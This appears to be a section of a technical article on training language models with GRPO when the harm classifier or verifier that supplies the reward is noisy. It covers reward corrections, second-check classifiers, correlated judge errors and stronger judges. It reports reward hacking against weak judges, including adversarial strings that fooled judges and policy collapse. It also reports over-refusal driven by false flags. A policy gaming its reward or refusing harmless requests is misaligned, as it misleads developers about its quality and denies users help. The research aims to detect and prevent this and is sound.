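A classifier can do well on a fixed test set but fail once a policy trains against it. Huang, Zeng and colleagues tested this with answer verifiers in *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025). At each checkpoint, they sampled 1,000 training prompts and had GPT-4o score the policy's answers. One fine-tuned verifier had done well in static tests, but after about 450 training iterations its rewards diverged sharply from GPT-4o's, and the policy later collapsed.

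An audit of a harm classifier should sample from the flagged responses rather than from all responses, because a thousand responses in the running example would contain only about 11 flags. A training step with 8,000 responses produces about 87 flags, so six steps produce more than 500.

Precision alone can be misleading because it can rise even when the classifier hasn't improved. In the earlier example with a harmless feature, training halves how often the feature appears but reduces harm by only 11%. Precision rises from 8.3% to about 11% because the policy has mostly learned to avoid text that the classifier wrongly flagged. Developers should therefore track correct and false flags per 100,000 responses separately. In this example, correct flags fall from 90 to 80 and false flags from about 1,000 to 630. With 500 labels at each checkpoint, only the drop in false flags would be clear.

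The training logs can help identify the feature. Software can compare the share of flagged responses that contain each word with the share of all responses that do. Reviewers then only have to read the flagged responses containing the words with the largest differences, to check whether those responses are actually harmful. The comparison should use responses to the same prompt where possible, since GRPO compares only those.

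Refusal rates, answer lengths and topics also need to be measured regularly on a fixed set of harmless prompts. The random-flag control described earlier shows how much these would change without any harm signal. A closer control would shuffle the real flags among the responses to each prompt. Each prompt would keep its number of flags, but the flags would no longer depend on the content of the responses. If, over several seeds, refusals rise with the real flags but not with the shuffled ones, the classifier's verdicts are probably the cause.

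Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting a verifier's error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training, along with a random-reward baseline and results by category. These recommendations would suit harm classifiers as well.

### Correcting the gradient

If the error rates are known, a developer can adjust the reward so that it is right on average. El Mansouri and colleagues use what is called a backward correction. With t as the share of harmful responses that the classifier flags, and r̃ as its reward, the corrected reward is

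$$\hat r=\frac{\tilde r-(1-t)}{J}$$

In the running example, an unflagged response gets 1.011 and a flagged one gets −0.112, so harmless responses average exactly 1 and harmful ones exactly 0. But a harmless response that the classifier flags gets the same −0.112 as a flagged harmful one, because the correction uses only the flag.

The gap between the two rewards grows by only 12%, and ordinary GRPO cancels this increase when it divides by the standard deviation. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore divide by an estimate of the standard deviation of the true rewards. With one flag in a group of eight, this increases the size of the flagged response's advantage by about 9%, whether the flag is right or wrong.

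Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, add a forward correction, which changes the weight of each response's gradient. It needs only the rate at which the verifier rejects correct answers, which corresponds to a harm classifier's false positive rate f. The simplest weights that have the right average are

$$w=\begin{cases}f & \text{if the response is not flagged}\\ f-1 & \text{if it is flagged}\end{cases}$$

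A harmless response then has an average weight of zero, and a harmful one has an average weight of −J. These weights equal the ordinary reward minus 1−f, which is 0.99 in the running example. The average reward in that example is 0.989, so subtracting the mean reward has nearly the same effect.

Both corrections have helped in mathematics. El Mansouri and colleagues raised scores by 2.3 to 6.7 percentage points with real reward models, whose J was 0.46 or 0.59. They used one pair of error rates for all prompts and did not divide by the standard deviation, so the correction multiplied every advantage by 1/J, which is equivalent to strengthening the reward relative to the KL penalty. According to Gupta and Joshi, Cai and colleagues raised scores by 1.2 to 2.8 points with real verifiers, and their forward correction raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the errors depended on the answer's format.

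Zhu and Kang tested the forward correction on wrong labels that followed the model's own mistakes, and it did not help even though they supplied the true error rate. Either correction also has little to fix when J is high and harm is rare. Most flags are then wrong because there are so many harmless responses, and no adjustment based on the flag alone can separate the correct flags from the wrong ones.

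Estimating the rates also requires many labels. El Mansouri and colleagues' bound implies that estimating J to within 10% with 95% confidence takes about 1,100 harmful and 1,100 harmless examples when J is 0.89. Finding that many harmful responses by random sampling would take over a million labels.

Correcting for each feature separately could do more. If the classifier wrongly flags 15% of harmless responses with a certain feature, using f = 0.15 for responses with that feature and 0.0026 for the others would remove the average push against it. The developer would first have to identify the feature and measure the classifier's error rate on it. El Mansouri and colleagues leave rates that vary by prompt to future work. The method also fails on a topic where the classifier flags everything.

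### Checking each flag a second time

A second classifier that rechecks flagged responses adds new information. Suppose it confirms 95% of the correct flags and 5% of the false ones. In 100,000 responses, the correct flags fall from 90 to about 86 and the false ones from 999 to about 50, so precision rises from 8.3% to 63%. J falls slightly, from 0.89 to 0.85, because the second classifier clears a few correct flags, but the share of variance in reward that harm accounts for rises from 7% to 54%.

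If the second check works equally well on responses with the harmless feature, it also changes what the policy learns first. Training had pushed about eight times as hard against the feature as against harm, but with the second check it pushes more than twice as hard against harm as against the feature. Only about 1% of responses need the check, so even a classifier that uses 50 times as much compute per response would increase the total compute for classification by only about half.

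The closest training experiment comes from mathematics. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 226,000 answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. Two language models agreed that 38.5% of them were correct, and a hand check of 200 of those found one mistake. The team then fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model to re-check every rejection during GRPO training. Adding this model to the rule-based checker raised average accuracy over four tests from 51.8% to 54.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 57.2% to 60.0% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and added 6% to the computation needed for training.

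Most of the gain came from a test of hard-to-check answers, and each model did slightly worse on one of the other three tests. The training problems were also ones on which the checker was known to make mistakes. Gupta and Joshi note that the paper doesn't report how often the second model accepts wrong answers. With a harm classifier, the second model's equivalent error would be clearing correct flags.

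All of this depends on the second classifier not repeating the first one's mistakes. A false positive rate of 5% on ordinary harmless text does not guarantee this, because the only harmless text the second classifier sees is text the first wrongly flagged. The next table shows precision when the second classifier confirms 95% of the correct flags and various shares of the false ones.

| Share of false flags confirmed | Precision |
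|---|---|
| 5% | 63% |
| 20% | 30% |
| 50% | 15% |
| 90% | 8.7% |

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much judges' errors overlap. Nine language models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority of 100 human annotators. The number of independent votes that k judges are worth is

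$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

where φ̄ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. It was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 independent ones. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time, and better ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to overlapping errors.

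If two harm classifiers had false positive rates of 1% and 5%, and the same 0.391 correlation on harmless text as Kohli's judges, the second would also flag about 90% of the harmless text that the first flagged, so requiring both to agree would barely improve precision. This comparison is rough, because Kohli's judges were wrong about a third of the time on a task with many debatable answers. But the three guard models that Stranisci and colleagues tested all flagged the same groups more often, so safety classifiers probably share some errors too.

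The overlap is easy to measure in advance. If reviewers collect 200 false flags and the second classifier confirms 10 of them, the overlap is about 5%. If it confirms 100, the developer needs a different classifier. *Audit-First VAPO* (2026), which sends uncertain cases to a second verifier from a different source, similarly reports how often the two verifiers fail together.

### Choosing prompts that produce more harm

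Precision also rises if the prompts draw more harmful responses. When 10% of responses are harmful, the classifier in the running example has a precision of 91%. If 5% of responses still contain the harmless feature, training pushes about eleven times as hard against harm as against the feature.

The developer may not need new prompts. In the earlier example, 1% of prompts were attacks that drew a harmful response 9% of the time. Applying the harm classifier only to those prompts would remove about 99% of the false flags and keep about 90% of the correct ones. But training would then not penalize harmful responses to ordinary prompts, and the developer would have to know which prompts are attacks.

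Classifiers may also make more mistakes on attack prompts, where even the harmless answers discuss dangerous subjects. With HaloGuard's error rates on WildGuardTest, precision at 10% prevalence would be 61% instead of 91%. The developer also has to keep replacing attacks that the policy has learned to resist.

Gains on attacks may not carry over to ordinary use. Ziegler and colleagues chose story openings that were likely to lead to injuries, so injuries made up 10% of their training data, compared with 2.4% of the unselected test set. Adding examples written to fool the filter made it harder to fool but did not measurably improve it on ordinary stories, partly because it already missed so few injuries there. They trained a classifier, so a policy might behave differently. The nearest example with a policy is from Lee and colleagues, who used 40% harmful prompts but did not vary that share.

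### Stronger judges

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) to grade answers against a rubric. Every 25 steps, they counted the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met but that three stronger models all rejected.

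| Judge | Wrong share of new credits, medicine | Wrong share of new credits, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the policy's score on HealthBench, a separate medical test, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong judge, the score was still rising at the end of training. Wrongly giving credit corresponds to missing harm, so these results don't show how a better judge affects false positives.

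Hardening a judge means training it on inputs that have fooled it. Gupta and Joshi report that Li, Wu and Liu did this with short strings of text that made a judge accept wrong answers. The average number of wrong acceptances during GRPO fell from 655 to 42 over ten seeds, and hardening prevented all eight collapses that had occurred on two datasets. A new search still found strings that fooled the hardened judges 8.75% to 31% of the time. To correct false positives in the same way, a developer would train the classifier on harmless responses it has flagged, which a regular audit would supply. The developer would need fresh samples to measure the result.

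Training with a more accurate judge does not always produce a much better policy. Gupta and Joshi cite xVerify, a verifier that was far more accurate than a rule-based checker but improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points.

Another option is to change the criteria during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes removing a random part of the rubric at every step and scoring all responses to a prompt on what is left, which makes it harder for the policy to rely on a template. A developer with several harm classifiers could pick one at random for each prompt. If only one of three classifiers wrongly flags a word, the average push against that word would fall by about two thirds, but it would not fall at all if all three made the same error.

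### Graded penalties and helpfulness

If false positives tend to be mild cases, scaling the penalty by severity could reduce their influence. For example, if correct flags have an average severity of 0.8 and false ones 0.2, harmful responses receive 26% of the total penalty, up from 8.3% when all flags count equally.

Standard GRPO cancels the effect of severity scores in most groups. If only one response in a group of eight is penalized, its advantage is −2.65 whether the severity is 0.2 or 0.8, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which shrinks in proportion to the penalty. Dr. GRPO omits this division, so the advantages are −0.175 and −0.7. A developer who adds severity scores therefore has to change the normalization too.

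A helpfulness reward scores refusals and vague answers lower than helpful ones, though it doesn't make the flags more accurate. As described earlier, it helped keep answers useful in training runs by the Qwen Team and by Lee and colleagues.

The helpfulness score also needs auditing. Gupta and Joshi report that, even with the strong judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, judges comparing whole answers without a rubric preferred the untrained model on 78.4% of prompts. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. A more accurate judge could not have fixed the problem, because the rubrics mostly rewarded including particular content.
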